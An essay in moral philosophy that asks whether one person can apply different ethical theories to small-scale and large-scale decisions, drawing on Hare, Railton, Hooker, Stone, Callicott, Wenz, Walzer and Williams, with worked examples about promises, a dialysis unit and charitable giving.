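Hare uses the term "intuitive thinking" for relying on principles like these, which we acquire through upbringing and experience. They have to be fairly simple so that we can learn them and so that each fits many situations that share only their main features. Someone without them would be like a driver who has to work out from scratch, at every moment, what to do with the steering wheel and the brake.

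To settle the conflict over the picnic, Hare thinks we need critical thinking, which does not rely on moral intuitions. He would describe the afternoon in full, without names, and look for a verdict he could accept for every situation exactly like it, including those in which he was one of the children or the friend. He argues that he could accept only a verdict that does the best, all in all, for everyone involved, so critical thinking leads to the same judgements as act utilitarianism. Many philosophers reject this argument, but the two levels of thinking do not depend on it, and Hare says a clear-headed Kantian could use them too.

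Hare says we need critical thinking to choose the principles we teach ourselves and our children, and to decide what to do when those principles conflict. In other cases, we should think critically to the extent that we can trust ourselves to do it well, which we learn from self-knowledge rather than philosophy. He imagines an archangel, who has superhuman knowledge and no human weaknesses and never needs intuitions, and a "prole", named after the working class in George Orwell's *1984*, who cannot think critically at all. Each of us resembles both to some degree. Hare's reasons for distrusting our critical thinking are lack of time, stress and our tendency to "cook" our reasoning to suit our own interests, and they don't include the number of people affected.

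Hare also separates the right act, which is whatever an archangel would choose, from the rational act, which is roughly the one most likely to be right. Anna can therefore act rationally by going to Ben's even if it turns out she should have gone to the food bank.

### When a simple rule beats calculation

Hare defends simple principles with an analogy that Goodin later used for laws. If seat belts reduce the risk of injury in 95 percent of severe collisions and increase it in 5 percent, a driver who wants to avoid injury should always wear one. Drivers don't try to guess before each trip whether a seat belt would increase their risk, but people do try to guess which promises are worth breaking.

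Suppose Anna has 100 chances to break a promise for something that looks better. Keeping the promise would do more good in 90 cases, and breaking it would do more good in the other ten. Every wrong choice loses 10 units of well-being. If she always keeps her promises, she chooses wrongly ten times and loses 100 units. If she works out the consequences each time and gets 20 of the cases wrong, she loses 200.

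When the stakes are equal, calculating does better than following the rule only if Anna's error rate is lower than the share of exceptions, which is 10 percent here. But Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, notes that counting right acts shows which method is better only if each act has the same amount of good at stake. Suppose that wrongly breaking a promise still loses 10 units, but wrongly keeping one loses 30. By calculating, Anna catches eight of the ten exceptions and saves 240 units. She also breaks 18 promises she should have kept, which loses 180. She ends up 60 units ahead of the rule-keeper even though she makes twice as many mistakes. If she also loses 1 unit in time and worry with each calculation, she ends up 40 behind.

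In general, let *p* be the share of exceptions and *e* the chance of an error. Let *A* be the loss from wrongly breaking a promise, *B* the loss from wrongly keeping one, and *c* the loss from time spent thinking. Calculating beats the rule when *p*(1 − *e*)*B* is greater than *e*(1 − *p*)*A* + *c*, which means that the expected gain from the exceptions she catches is greater than the expected loss from the promises she wrongly breaks and the time she spends.

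We can see the effect of scale by multiplying everything at stake by 1,000, as if Anna were deciding for a city, while keeping the time and effort that thinking takes the same.

| Case (100 decisions) | Saved by catching exceptions | Lost by wrongly breaking promises | Cost of thinking | Calculating compared with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% errors, equal stakes | 80 | 180 | 0 | −100 |
| 20% errors, exceptions matter more | 240 | 180 | 0 | +60 |
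| The same, and thinking takes effort | 240 | 180 | 100 | −40 |
| The same, with 1,000 times as much at stake | 240,000 | 180,000 | 100 | +59,900 |
| The same, with 30% errors | 210,000 | 270,000 | 100 | −60,100 |

When more is at stake, a decision is more likely to be worth the time it takes, so a government has good reason to spend months on a health budget, while Anna shouldn't take that long to plan a Saturday. But higher stakes also multiply the harm from mistakes. With these figures, and leaving aside the time and effort of thinking, calculating does better only if the error rate is below 25 percent, whether Anna is deciding for a friend or a city.

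### Scale, or time, information and bias?

The case for calculating at large scales therefore depends on whether people's calculations get better, or their habits get worse, as decisions grow. Schubert and Caviola offer some evidence about habits in *Virtues for Real-World Utilitarians*, where they point out that our feelings do not grow in proportion to the suffering in front of us. In one study they describe, researchers told participants that supporting arthritis research was more effective than supporting cancer research, and most participants still chose cancer. The most effective charities, they say, do at least a hundred times as much good as typical ones. Kindness works well enough with friends, whose needs we can see, but it is a poor guide to donating a million pounds.

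It is less clear that calculations improve at larger scales. Officials have statistics and staff, as Goodin stressed, and they know how average patients fare. But Schubert and Caviola also say that it is extraordinarily hard to assess how our actions will affect the distant future, which is one of the largest scales. They add that people favour evidence for politically convenient views and overrate their own expertise. A minister whose career depends on a policy has at least as much reason to distort the calculation as Anna has when she is tired and doesn't want to carry Ben's sofa.

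Small decisions can also meet all the conditions for calculating. A family choosing a care home for their father may have three months, good information about him and no wish to deceive themselves, and they would do well to compare the homes carefully. A government in the first week of an epidemic is deciding for millions and may have neither the time nor the facts to calculate. If both chose their method strictly by scale, the family would rely on habit and the government would calculate, and each might do better with the other's method.

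Schubert and Caviola nevertheless recommend something close to switching by scale. They think utilitarians should allow themselves to favour people they have strong personal relationships with and be impartial towards everyone else. One of their reasons is that family feeling is very hard to change. They say attempts at communal child-rearing on Israeli kibbutzim largely failed because parents wanted to keep their special relationship with their children. Favouring compatriots is easier to overcome, and overcoming it does more good because money often goes further abroad. But they draw the line by how close people are to us, not by how many people a decision affects.

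Anna has a third option besides the simple rule and calculation. Suppose six of the ten exceptions are medical emergencies, which anyone can recognise. If she keeps her promises except in a medical emergency, she saves 180 units compared with the simple rule and breaks no promise wrongly. Calculating saved her only 60, even before we counted the effort. She does the critical thinking in advance, when she chooses the rule, and doesn't have to do any on the day.

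### Rule consequentialism and the prevention of disaster

A two-level utilitarian would welcome that improved rule but would still judge each act by its own results, whereas a rule consequentialist judges the act by the rule. Rule consequentialism has several versions. Driver, in an *Introduction* (2001) to a set of essays on consequentialism and character, distinguishes rules that would do the most good in the world as it is from rules that would do the most good if most people accepted them. Brad Hooker defends the second kind in *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000). On his view, an act is wrong if it breaks the rules that we could expect to do the most good if nearly everyone in each new generation learned to accept them. He counts the burden of teaching the rules as part of their consequences.

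One of Hooker's rules requires people to prevent disasters, even if that means breaking other rules. Anna may not break her promise for a slightly better Saturday, but she must break it if the food bank is on fire. People therefore follow rules in ordinary life and act on consequences in an emergency, and a single theory justifies both. This closely resembles threshold deontology, the view that constraints hold until enough is at stake, but Hooker justifies it by arguing that accepting such rules would do the most good.

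Hooker can therefore say that Anna was right to go to Ben's, whereas Hare and Railton would have to say it was the wrong act, if only slightly. The clause about disasters helps less with the health budget, because people suffer whichever treatment loses its money. A rule consequentialist would have to ask which rule for budget-holders would do the most good once everyone had accepted it, counting its effect on people who are afraid of kidney failure.

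The standard objection is that rule consequentialism collapses into calculating case by case. Sidgwick had already observed that an exception made on general grounds is a more complicated rule. He imagined a man who lies when somebody asks how he voted in a secret ballot. The lie does little harm to trust, because it only makes people doubt answers to that question, and the ballot is meant to keep votes secret. So a rule against lying that makes an exception for secret ballots does more good than one that doesn't. We can add an exception for every case where breaking a rule would do more good, until the rules are so detailed that they recommend exactly what an act utilitarian would. Hare credits this point to the philosopher David Lyons and accepts it for rules that can be as specific as we like.

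Hooker answers that nobody could teach or learn such rules. People would forget the exceptions, misapply them, and invent new ones whenever it suited them. They would also lose trust in one another, since they could never be sure which exception someone else might claim. Once we account for these problems, the best rules are fairly few and simple, which is what Hare says about the principles we learn as children. This is a good reply to the charge of collapse, but it works only if "disaster" is read narrowly. If any loss counted as a disaster, the clause would just tell people to do whatever is best.

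Railton objects instead that the best rules for a world in which everyone accepts them may have terrible results in a world where people don't. Hooker's clause deals with terrible results but not with less serious ones. If Anna knows that breaking her promise would do slightly more good, it is hard to see why she should care how much good the rule would do if everyone accepted it. A rule consequentialist can reply that we expect moral rules to be ones everybody could share, but that may not satisfy someone who became a consequentialist because they think results are what matter.

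*Second order consequentialism* (Nilekani 2022), a doctoral thesis at Birkbeck, University of London, takes the idea further by arguing that we should adopt whichever moral principles would have the best consequences if we adopted them. These principles need not be rules or form a single theory. Nilekani argues that we both do and should apply different standards to small-scale and large-scale cases, and that different theories govern our dealings with friends and with strangers. This view directly justifies switching theories by scale, because the good that would come of adopting the whole scheme explains why each theory applies where it does. It also provides a way to settle cases where the theories overlap, such as Ben's dialysis unit, although working out which way of dividing cases between them would do the most good would itself be a very large calculation.

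### Do the useful theories deserve standing of their own?

The first commenter on the forum post argued that utilitarianism already accounts for the whole pattern, which would leave nothing for separate theories to explain. The contributor conceded that some sort of consequentialism probably lies underneath the other theories, but denied that this made them just utilitarianism with some rules of thumb. Classical mechanics emerges from quantum mechanics at large scales, yet physicists still regard it as a field in its own right, and students use it directly to work out how a ball rolls down a slope. In the same way, virtue ethics and deontology might emerge from utilitarianism at certain scales and still deserve study for what we can learn from them about living our lives or running a society. The contributor also asked why, if utilitarianism with rules of thumb simply is virtue ethics at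 some scale, we shouldn't call it that. The contributor later withdrew support for this reply.

Part of it is worth keeping. A person learns how to be a good friend from good friends, novels and perhaps Aristotle, and hardly at all from the principle of utility. But the comparison with classical mechanics leads the contributor back to Kulveit's picture, in which one theory takes priority at every scale. Virtue ethics would then have a place in education and practice, but would not help determine what makes an act right.

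Commenters had a similar argument about Will Newsome's *Virtue Ethics for Consequentialists*, a post on LessWrong, a forum about clear reasoning. Newsome thought that virtue ethics suits people with limited minds, even if Mill and Bentham had better ideas about policy. One commenter asked whether this was just indirect consequentialism. Another proposed a test in which the only way to fund saving the world is to become a gangster and cultivate mercilessness and greed. As with Anna's Saturday, a person has changed the criterion of rightness only if they would refuse even when the plan was certain to work.

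### Rule by an enlightened few

If some people calculate and others follow rules, the people who calculate may have reason to keep quiet about it. Sidgwick saw that a rule can sometimes work best when most people keep it and a few don't. Everyone can accept that some people choose not to marry, because the desire to marry does not depend on moral approval and will persist. But if everyone accepted that people may lie when they like, the feeling against lying would soon disappear. Someone who breaks the rule against lying for the general good therefore needs other people to go on believing in it.

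Sidgwick concluded that it may be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do openly. He thought such cases were very rare, since secrecy damages a person's habits of honesty and society cannot disapprove of what it cannot see. He also thought it better to keep the doctrine itself fairly secret, and that a utilitarian might reasonably want most people to reject utilitarianism. Bernard Williams condemned this as "Government House utilitarianism", a reference to the residences of British colonial governors, who ruled people they did not expect to share their reasoning.

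Some utilitarians accept the implication. In *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010), Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defend Sidgwick and argue that we can have reason to accept consequentialism even while we disapprove of some of what follows from it. Railton argues that critics cannot simply require that we always be able to teach a moral theory openly, since teaching a theory is an act with consequences like any other. He imagines a demon who punishes humanity whenever people fail to reason like Kantians. Consequentialists in that world should become Kantians, but what makes acts right would not have changed.

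Hare tries to avoid the problem by dividing each mind instead of society. He says everyone is partly archangel and partly prole. That answers Williams well if Anna does both kinds of thinking herself. But switching by scale brings the problem back, because officials make most large decisions and other people mostly make small ones. If officials judge by totals while encouraging the public to believe in rules that officials privately think are merely useful, the result is Government House utilitarianism. Goodin's requirement that policies be public would prevent this, and a utilitarian has good reasons to support it. But she supports it because secrecy usually does harm, so she cannot promise never to make an exception. That will not satisfy someone who thinks citizens have a right to know.

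### Loyalty that has a justification

Railton himself is concerned with how calculating affects love. His character John, a model husband, explains his care for his wife Anne by saying that people should help each other when they are in a good position to, and that he knows her needs better than anyone. Anne could reasonably be hurt, since she might have hoped he cared for her at least partly for her sake. Another husband, Juan, says that he loves his wife Linda and that it means a lot to him to do things for her. When a friend asks about needier people, Juan answers that the world is better when people can have relationships like theirs, and that those who try to save the world by themselves burn out.

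In an example of Railton's, Juan does not act for the sake of the general good, but he would live differently if he thought his way of life was morally indefensible. Railton calls someone like him a sophisticated consequentialist, a person committed to doing the most good overall but not to any particular way of deciding. Railton compares him to a tennis player whose obsession with winning spoils his game. When a coach advises the player to concentrate on the game itself, he comes to love it for its own sake and wins more often. The player hasn't deceived himself, although he would have dropped the coach's advice if it had not worked.

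In Railton's example, Juan and Linda live in different cities and meet every other week. One week she seems depressed, and he makes an extra trip, although he knows that the fare would do more good if he gave it to Oxfam to dig a well in a drought-stricken village. Railton says that Juan acts wrongly but may be right to have the character that leads him to do so, because a man who could have stayed at home would have been less devoted to Linda, and might have become cynical and done less good over his lifetime.

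Cocking and Oakley (1995) object to Juan's standing commitment, not to his motives on the day. They argue that kinds of relationship differ partly in the conditions that govern them, so a friendship that a person maintains only on condition that it serves the overall good may not be friendship at all. Railton had already replied that nearly all commitments depend on something, and that this does not make a friend expendable. That's true, but it matters what the commitment depends on. Ben could accept that Anna would end their friendship if he became violent, but he would find it harder to accept that she would end it if the food bank found a better use for her Saturdays, even if he were sure it never would.

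Hare gives some reason to think that Anna can be loyal even if she believes that loyalty is only useful. He imagines smuggling a woman out of East Berlin in his luggage and lying to the guards. He is convinced that he ought to lie but feels guilty anyway, and says he would be a morally worse man if he felt no guilt. A well-trained conscience can therefore survive a judgement that goes against it, though it may be less likely to survive years of believing that it is only a tool. Railton avoids this difficulty because he does not think loyalty is only useful. He counts friendship as good in itself, along with happiness, knowledge and several other things, which a utilitarian who counts only well-being cannot do.

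Anna could instead try what *The Alienation Objection*, an article on a website about utilitarianism, calls the subsumption strategy. Williams had complained that impartial theories give people "one thought too many" when someone they love needs help. On this strategy, concern for the general good includes direct concern for each individual, so Anna can care about Ben for his own sake, just as she cares about everybody else for theirs. This makes her motive warmer but doesn't give Ben priority over other people.

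Driver discusses a case Hare took from Williams, in which a father struggling out of a crashed plane can save either his son or a medical researcher who is about to find a cure for cancer. The decision is deeply personal, but a great many lives depend on it. A consequentialist like Railton can praise the father for saving his son but has to say he did the wrong thing. David Brink thinks the father has a duty to save his son. Driver asks whether partial concern would still be good in a world where it produced no more benefit than impartial concern. If it would, two-level utilitarianism cannot explain why, however well it describes how parents should think.

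### Tolerating inner conflict

All these replies assume that Anna, when she reflects, is a utilitarian. Sebo (2015), in *Utilitarianism, Multiplicity and Liberalism*, argues that she need not be wholly utilitarian. Utilitarians often support a liberal society because people with different values can try out different ways of living, divide up work and learn from one another. Sebo thinks a person whose beliefs and values change from one setting to another can gain the same benefits, and can also keep a misfortune in one part of life from spoiling the rest. The drawback is inner conflict, much as a diverse society has social conflict. Sebo concludes that utilitarians should not try to impose a single set of beliefs and values on themselves, and that this applies even to their belief that they should maximise utility.

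This lets Anna sincerely believe at home that loyalty matters for its own sake, instead of being loyal while thinking that loyalty is only useful. But Sebo's reasons for accepting the arrangement are utilitarian, and they apply only if it does more good than a settled mind would. They give the part of Anna that believes in loyalty no reason to put up with the part that counts totals, and they don't determine which part should guide her when Ben's dialysis unit comes up for closure.

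## Can one person hold two rival moral theories at once?

Sebo's reasons for accepting a divided mind are utilitarian, so a single theory still justifies the division. The American legal scholar Christopher Stone proposed a division that no single theory justifies. In *Earth and Other Ethics* (1987), he suggested that each of us should keep several moral theories and use whichever suits the problem. In Callicott's summary (*Silencing Philosophers*, 1999), a US senator would use utilitarianism for public policy and, in private life, Kantian ethics, a form of deontology that forbids treating a person merely as a means. He would use a theory of animal rights when animals were at stake and, for land, the "land ethic" of the forester Aldo Leopold, who judged acts by whether they tend to keep the community of living things whole, stable and beautiful.

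### Stone's maps

Stone had earlier argued that a wilderness could hold legal rights, as a company does, with a body such as the Sierra Club acting as its guardian. Critics objected that this made the whole nonhuman world fit a human model. Omundson (1992), in *Moral Pluralism, Nonsentient Nature, and Sustainable Ways of Life*, describes how Stone then gave up looking for one standard that would fit everything. He divided morality into what he called planes, each with a list of the things that count, such as persons, sentient animals or species, and rules for dealing with them. Similarly, anyone who uses geometry accepts points, lines and angles along with the axioms that govern them.

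Stone compared the planes to maps. A road map and a relief map show different features of the same country, and neither is the correct one. His main example was a plan to lease the bed of the Beaufort Sea, off Alaska, for oil drilling. The platforms would stand in the path of the bowhead whale, an endangered species, and the explosions used to survey the seabed might deafen the whales. If the whales moved north to avoid the drilling, they would be out of reach of the Inupiat, who have hunted them for generations. Stone wanted whoever made the decision to lay several maps over one another, one showing what people want and others showing what the whales suffer, what happens to the species and what happens to Inupiat culture.

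He didn't expect the theories to conflict often, since many problems need only one, and where several apply they will often support the same action. If they did conflict, he thought it was too much to ask a moral philosophy to always give one clear answer. He didn't regard this as relativism. He wrote that some answers may be "really right", but that we find them by using several theories, each in its own domain.

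A person can consistently follow different rules in separate domains. Someone who drives on the left in Britain and on the right in France does not contradict herself. Similarly, "choose the policy with the best total outcome" and "never lie to a friend" are compatible as long as nobody has to follow both at once.

### The bison in the ice

The environmental philosopher J. Baird Callicott thought people would often have to choose between conflicting theories. In *The Case against Moral Pluralism* (1990), he objected that Stone doesn't specify what to do when two of his theories require incompatible things. Callicott's example is a bison trapped in a frozen river. Someone who cares about animal welfare should pull it out, because it is suffering and will drown. Someone who cares about ecosystems should leave it there, because people ought not to interfere with natural selection. A pluralist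 of Stone's kind accepts both theories equally, and both apply, since there is no reason to call this a problem about animals rather than about nature. He therefore has no way to choose between them.

The instruction to leave the bison alone is real. The National Park Service's *Why Yellowstone Doesn't Rescue Wildlife* explains that rescue would shield animals from natural selection, make the park more like a zoo, and use up money that could pay for wider conservation. The case is also about scale, because the bison is a single animal in pain and its death is a small event in the ecosystem.

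In *Evaluating Callicott's Attack on Stone's Moral Pluralism*, Domsky (2001) gives three answers to Callicott. He points out that Stone does have a way to settle conflicts: reflecting until one judgement feels right. Stone thought that experience, argument and even novels could train this sense, so its judgements need not be whims. Domsky also doubts that a moral theory has to settle every conflict. W. D. Ross, who believed in a single theory, held that our duties conflict and that no formula ranks them. Finally, Domsky argues that Callicott can't decide about the bison either.

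The comparison with Ross helps Stone less than Domsky suggests. Ross's prima facie duties are considerations that count for or against an act and can be outweighed, so two of them can conflict without contradiction. But utilitarianism and any complete rival to it are claims about what makes an act right, all things considered. Someone who weighs the utilitarian verdict against the Kantian one and follows whichever feels stronger has reduced both theories to considerations. That may be sensible, but neither a utilitarian nor a Kantian would recognise the result as their own theory.

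Domsky's remark about Callicott's own view is more damaging. Callicott thinks that duties come from belonging to communities, including a family, a profession, a nation and the community of living things, and that all of these duties rest on moral feeling. He describes having to decide whether to give a permanent post to a junior colleague who was a friend but less than brilliant. One community required him to maintain academic standards, and the other required him to help his friends. Callicott says that describing both duties in terms of community helped him decide, and he decided against his friend.

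Domsky asks how that vocabulary helps with the bison. A person on the riverbank has one feeling for the animal and another for the ecosystem, and calling both of them feelings does not show which should prevail. Cheney (1991), in *Callicott's "Metaphysics of Morals"*, also denied that the idea of community unifies ethics. He argued that we could rank our communities only if they all belonged to a larger community that set the order, and Callicott does not seem to want one. Callicott later added a rule that our closer and older communities come first unless stronger interests are at stake in a more distant one. Domsky finds this rule too vague to use, because it is hard to say whether a person's tie to a wild bison is closer than his tie to the river valley, or what would count as the valley's interest.

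So a single theory does not guarantee an answer. But Callicott's rule, though vague, applies to both sides of a conflict. An official who used it could explain to the friend she disappointed what had outweighed his claim, while Stone's senator could only say that the verdict felt right.

### The beliefs that come with a theory

Callicott thought his other objection was deeper, and it would apply even if moral theories never gave conflicting instructions. He argued that anyone who adopts a moral theory also adopts a view of human psychology, an idea of the highest good and a test of who or what matters morally.

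Bentham thought that pleasure is the only good, that people are creatures who seek it and avoid pain, and that any creature matters if it can suffer. Kant thought that only a good will is good without qualification, and that people matter because they are rational and can govern themselves by a moral law. Suppose the senator votes in the afternoon for a dam that will flood a village and benefit a million people downstream, because the total benefits exceed the losses. At dinner he refuses to deceive his wife for the sake of a larger benefit, because she has a dignity that no quantity of pleasure can outweigh. If she has that dignity, the villagers have it too, even when he is voting on a bill that affects them.

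The comparison with driving fails because nobody believes that the left is truly the correct side of the road, so a driver gives up no belief at the border. The senator does give up a belief when he switches moral theories. Callicott argues in *Moral Monism in Environmental Ethics Defended* (1994) that the senator must endorse contradictory moral philosophies either at the same time or in rotation. If he holds them at the same time, he believes a contradiction, and if he alternates, he changes his mind about human nature on his way home without any new evidence.

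Callicott supports interpersonal pluralism, in which some people in a society are Kantians and others utilitarians. He objects to intrapersonal pluralism, in which one person is both, and compares it to a split personality.

Domsky replies that Callicott mistakes what a thoughtful person is looking for. Before we ask for a coherent outlook that seems true, he says, we want to know whether one exists. He borrows a point from the philosopher Anthony Weston, who thought environmental values were still too new for anyone to insist on a single system. That is a good reason not to claim to have found the one true theory, but it isn't a reason to believe two theories when at least one of them is false. A person who hasn't found a satisfactory theory can keep the particular judgements she is sure of and leave the foundations open. Many people who switch theories by scale would probably say, if pressed,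 that they are doing this.

Another way out is to treat the theories as instruments. Ulutürk (2024), in *Callicott and the Issue of Pluralism in Environmental Ethics*, reports the suggestion that Callicott sees a moral theory as part of the self, so that holding two would divide the person, whereas Stone sees it as something outside the self that a person can use or set aside. The comparison with maps supports the instrumental reading only up to a point, because two maps of the same country have to agree about where the rivers are, while Kant and Bentham disagree about why people matter. If the senator believes neither theory and uses each only because it gives good guidance in its domain, something else must make that guidance good. In that case he has changed only his decision procedure and still has one criterion of rightness, which he has not stated.

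Omundson notes that the philosopher Gary Varner found Stone wavering on this point. Stone sometimes seems to say that there are several moral principles that cannot be reduced to one, and sometimes only that it is useful to divide up the problems. *Earth and Other Ethics* is attractive partly because it moves between these two claims. It is easy to defend the view that different theories are useful in different places, but Callicott attacked the view that they are true there.

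### Many principles or many theories

Callicott distinguishes between having many principles and having many theories, and unlike a utilitarian, he does not want a single rule for everything. A religious person may follow one commandment against false witness and another against adultery. The two apply in different circumstances, but the theory that a good and wise God gave both unites them. Callicott thinks the idea of community unites his own duties to relatives, fellow citizens and forests in the same way. He was once tempted to make Leopold's principle about the community of living things his only principle, but he dropped the idea after critics pointed out that it would have monstrous implications, because people do so much damage to ecosystems.

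Varner's *No Holism without Pluralism* (1991) argues that Callicott's view contains the same split that Callicott condemned in Stone's. We usually say that a human being matters because she can think, feel and care what happens to her. An ecosystem can do none of these things, so if it matters for its own sake, Varner argues, it must matter for a different reason. Callicott would then need two accounts of what makes something matter.

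The philosopher Peter Wenz objected that Varner relies on the usual reason for thinking that people matter, and that Callicott might have a different one. Callicott does, since he thinks that people and ecosystems both matter to us through community. This keeps his theory unified, but a stranger's claim not to be tortured does not seem to depend on what community we share with him. A theory that made it depend on that would be less believable than one with two sources of moral importance.

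Wenz also thought that Stone and Callicott were using the word "pluralism" for several positions. He distinguished three of them in *Minimal, Moderate, and Extreme Moral Pluralism* (1993).

| Kind of pluralism | What a person accepts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | A theory with no mechanical procedure that settles every case | Any known moral theory, including utilitarianism when two acts would do equal good |
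| Moderate | One theory with several independent principles, none derived from a master principle | Wenz's own view and, he argues, Callicott's |
| Extreme | Several theories with different foundations, each used for its own kind of problem | Stone's senator |

Everyone is committed to minimal pluralism, so it is no cause for concern. Wenz agreed with Callicott about extreme pluralism and added that it is inconsistent with integrity in the moral life. He defended moderate pluralism. The main difference from Stone's view is that a moderate pluralist brings all her principles to every situation. If she accepts a duty to keep promises, she considers it whenever she could keep or break one, whether at home or in the Senate.

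Domsky doubts that holding several theories differs much from holding one theory with several principles. He says a theory is only a collection of principles, so a person with three theories of two principles each could call them one theory with six. Wenz sets aside principles that are irrelevant to a situation, and Stone sets aside those that are irrelevant to a domain. In both cases, a principle gets a weight of zero because it does not apply. Domsky therefore thinks that Stone, Wenz and Callicott are all roughly moderate pluralists, and that Callicott has no grounds to accuse Stone of incoherence. Callicott also worries that pluralism helps scoundrels, and Domsky replies that Callicott's own view would help them just as much.

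Anna's promise to keep Ben's dialysis unit open shows a difference that Domsky overlooks. A moderate pluralist in her place gives the promise some weight at the budget meeting because she is about to break it, though she may decide that her duty to the public outweighs it. Someone who strictly applies one theory to private life and another to policy may also close the unit, but gives the promise no weight beyond any effect that breaking it has on the total good. On that view, promises between friends fall under the theory for private life. A principle can properly have no weight when the facts it concerns are absent, but it is much harder to see why it should have none when they are present, merely because the decision is about policy.

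Switching by scale can mean two things. If a person's principles carry different weights at different scales, she is a moderate pluralist, and neither of Callicott's objections has much force against her. If she replaces one whole theory with another when the scale changes, she faces both objections.

### Where should $100 go?

Stone was willing to leave conflicts to feeling because he thought they would be rare. Most of us will never have to decide what to do about a bison in a frozen river. But a reader asked the forum contributor whether to spend $100 on one's family or give it to a malaria charity, and people with money to spare face that kind of choice whenever they buy anything.

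The contributor's single parent has a daughter who needs medicine for an illness that is painful but not fatal. Suppose the medicine costs $100, and the same money would buy twenty bed nets that protect forty people and have a one-in-fifty chance of saving someone's life. (These figures are invented.) The parent asks which moral theory applies.

The parent's decision falls at both the small and the large scale, rather than near the border between them. If scale means the number of people affected, the charity affects forty and the medicine one or two, so this looks like a large decision for the utilitarian to make. If it means the role of the person deciding, the parent is acting privately, and the answer should come from what a loving parent would do. If it means how much each person stands to lose, the forty people each face a very small risk of death while the daughter is certain to be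 in pain, so the stakes could be called low or high. The wording also affects how large the decision seems. "Shall I buy my daughter's medicine?" sounds domestic and "What is the best use of $100?" sounds global, yet the parent answers both by spending the same $100.

The parent still has to choose between the daughter and the strangers, and several people have suggested how.

Another reader of the forum post proposed that one's own child matters no more than any other, but that most children already have parents looking after them, so one's own child is the one nobody else will help. A further reply pointed out that many children have no such parents. The suggestion is entirely utilitarian, much like Goodin's defence of special responsibilities, so it ends the conflict by keeping only one theory.

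Stone himself suggested that we might put some planes ahead of others up to a certain point. For example, our duties to people could come first until everybody had a standard of living somewhat above subsistence, after which we would also consider the claims of animals and future generations. A parent could adapt this by meeting the family's basic needs first, then putting bed nets ahead of holiday presents. Callicott likewise says that one may well deprive one's children of a trip to Disneyland to help starving people on another continent. But his later rule, which puts the closer community first except when stronger interests are at stake further away, seems to lead to a different result. If dying of malaria is worse than a painful illness, the parent should apparently buy the nets. The rule doesn't settle whether a one-in-fifty chance of preventing a death is a "stronger interest" than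 certain pain.

Wenz offers a third approach in *Concentric Circle Pluralism* (1989), a reply to the philosopher Holmes Rolston. He imagines each of us at the centre of a set of circles, with the people closest to us in the inner ones. He thinks his daughters have a right to cosmetic orthodontics from him, while most other people could justify paying for it only on a different principle, such as the utilitarian one. Rolston had asked whether this means that two people facing the same event could be under the pull of different theories, and Wenz said it does. Relationships affect the reason for an obligation as well as its strength. This explains well why the parent and a passing stranger should think differently about the medicine. But the parent must still weigh the daughter's right against the needs of forty people in the outer circles, and Wenz accepts that this takes good judgement.

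All these proposals except the utilitarian one place the family's claim and the strangers' claim under a single rule or a single act of judgement. A parent who answers in this way keeps the same theory as the numbers grow. It includes a principle about her family, a principle about everyone else, and some idea of how the two bear on each other. To remain an extreme pluralist, she would have to say that loyalty decides the question when she thinks of it as a family matter and that the total decides it when she doesn't.

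### Dirty hands

If Anna weighs everything and closes the dialysis unit, then on a strict division between theories nothing is left of her promise to Ben. She made the promise as a friend but closed the unit as an official, and the theory for officials supported closing it. Most people would find her alarming if she felt that the promise no longer counted for anything.

In a 1973 essay on dirty hands, the political philosopher Michael Walzer imagined a leader who must decide whether to order the torture of a captured rebel who probably knows where bombs are hidden in apartment buildings around the city. The leader believes that torture is always wrong, but he gives the order because he is convinced he must do so to save the people who would otherwise die. Walzer thought that the leader may be right to give the order and that he still does something wrong, and that a good man in his position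 would know this and feel guilty. His guilt is evidence that he has not come to see torture as merely a policy.

Hare's guilt over lying to the guards in Berlin is a useful feeling that happens to be mistaken on that occasion, because the lie was the right act. Walzer's leader, by contrast, has dirty hands because his private judgement is still true after the public one has prevailed.

Many philosophers think nobody can act wrongly by doing what she ought to do, but we can make sense of the idea, at least in a case like Anna's. She can be right to close the unit, all things considered, and still have wronged Ben, because he had a claim on her that she did not meet. His claim was outweighed, but she still owes him something. She ought to tell him herself before he reads about it, apologise, and perhaps drive him to the hospital that will now treat him. No calculation about kidneys and hips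 would have shown that she in particular owed him this, but a moderate pluralist can easily explain it.

Walzer's position is a rival to switching theories by scale, though it can look like an example of it. Walzer's leader acts on consequences when the stakes are very high, as a switcher would, but the prohibition on torture still applies. Someone who believed it had lapsed would have no reason to feel guilty or to hesitate the next time.

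### Williams on integrity

A utilitarian may suspect that an official who agonises over her dirty hands cares too much about her own moral purity, and would suspect this more strongly if she refused to get her hands dirty at all. Bernard Williams examined this charge in *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence*. In his central case, a man is invited to shoot someone and told that, if he refuses, somebody else will shoot that person and several others. By refusing, he may seem to care more about his own virtue than about other people's lives.

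Williams kept this apart from the political problem. Public officials, he said, have a relation to citizens who expect results from them, and can know what achieving those results will involve. The clearest cases arise in international affairs, which are also less governed by moral expectations than most of settled life. It is an open question how far officials' personal moral judgement should count at all, and Williams wanted to discuss people whose own judgement plainly does.

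He answers that self-indulgence depends on what a person is thinking about. A generous man thinks about what somebody needs, while a self-indulgent one thinks about his own generosity and enjoys the thought of expressing it. Acting out of love for Isolde differs from acting out of concern for one's image as a great Tristan. Someone who refuses to shoot because he cannot bring himself to kill an innocent person isn't self-indulgent. A utilitarian can be, if he abandons a person who depends on him and cares more about being the sort of man who makes hard choices than about the people who benefit. So if Anna fought to keep the unit open because Ben needs it and she gave him her word, a utilitarian could call her mistaken but not self-indulgent. He could fairly call her self-indulgent if she did it to go on thinking of herself as a loyal friend, or if she closed it to admire her own toughness.

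According to Williams, integrity has no motive of its own and isn't a virtue in the way that generosity and courage are. A person shows integrity by acting from the dispositions that are most deeply her own, and by having the strength to do so. On this account, a person can have integrity without having a single moral theory. If Anna cares as deeply about a fair health service as she does about Ben, she can show integrity in acting on either concern. When Wenz says that extreme pluralism is inconsistent with integrity, he seems to mean something closer to wholeness, a life in which the same principles are present throughout. Omundson suggests a connection between the two ideas. Stone had no fixed order for his planes, and Omundson thinks that the way of life a person is committed to could supply one. That would explain why a nurse and a finance minister might settle the same conflict differently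 without either being arbitrary, though a patient may not want his treatment to depend on the minister's way of life.

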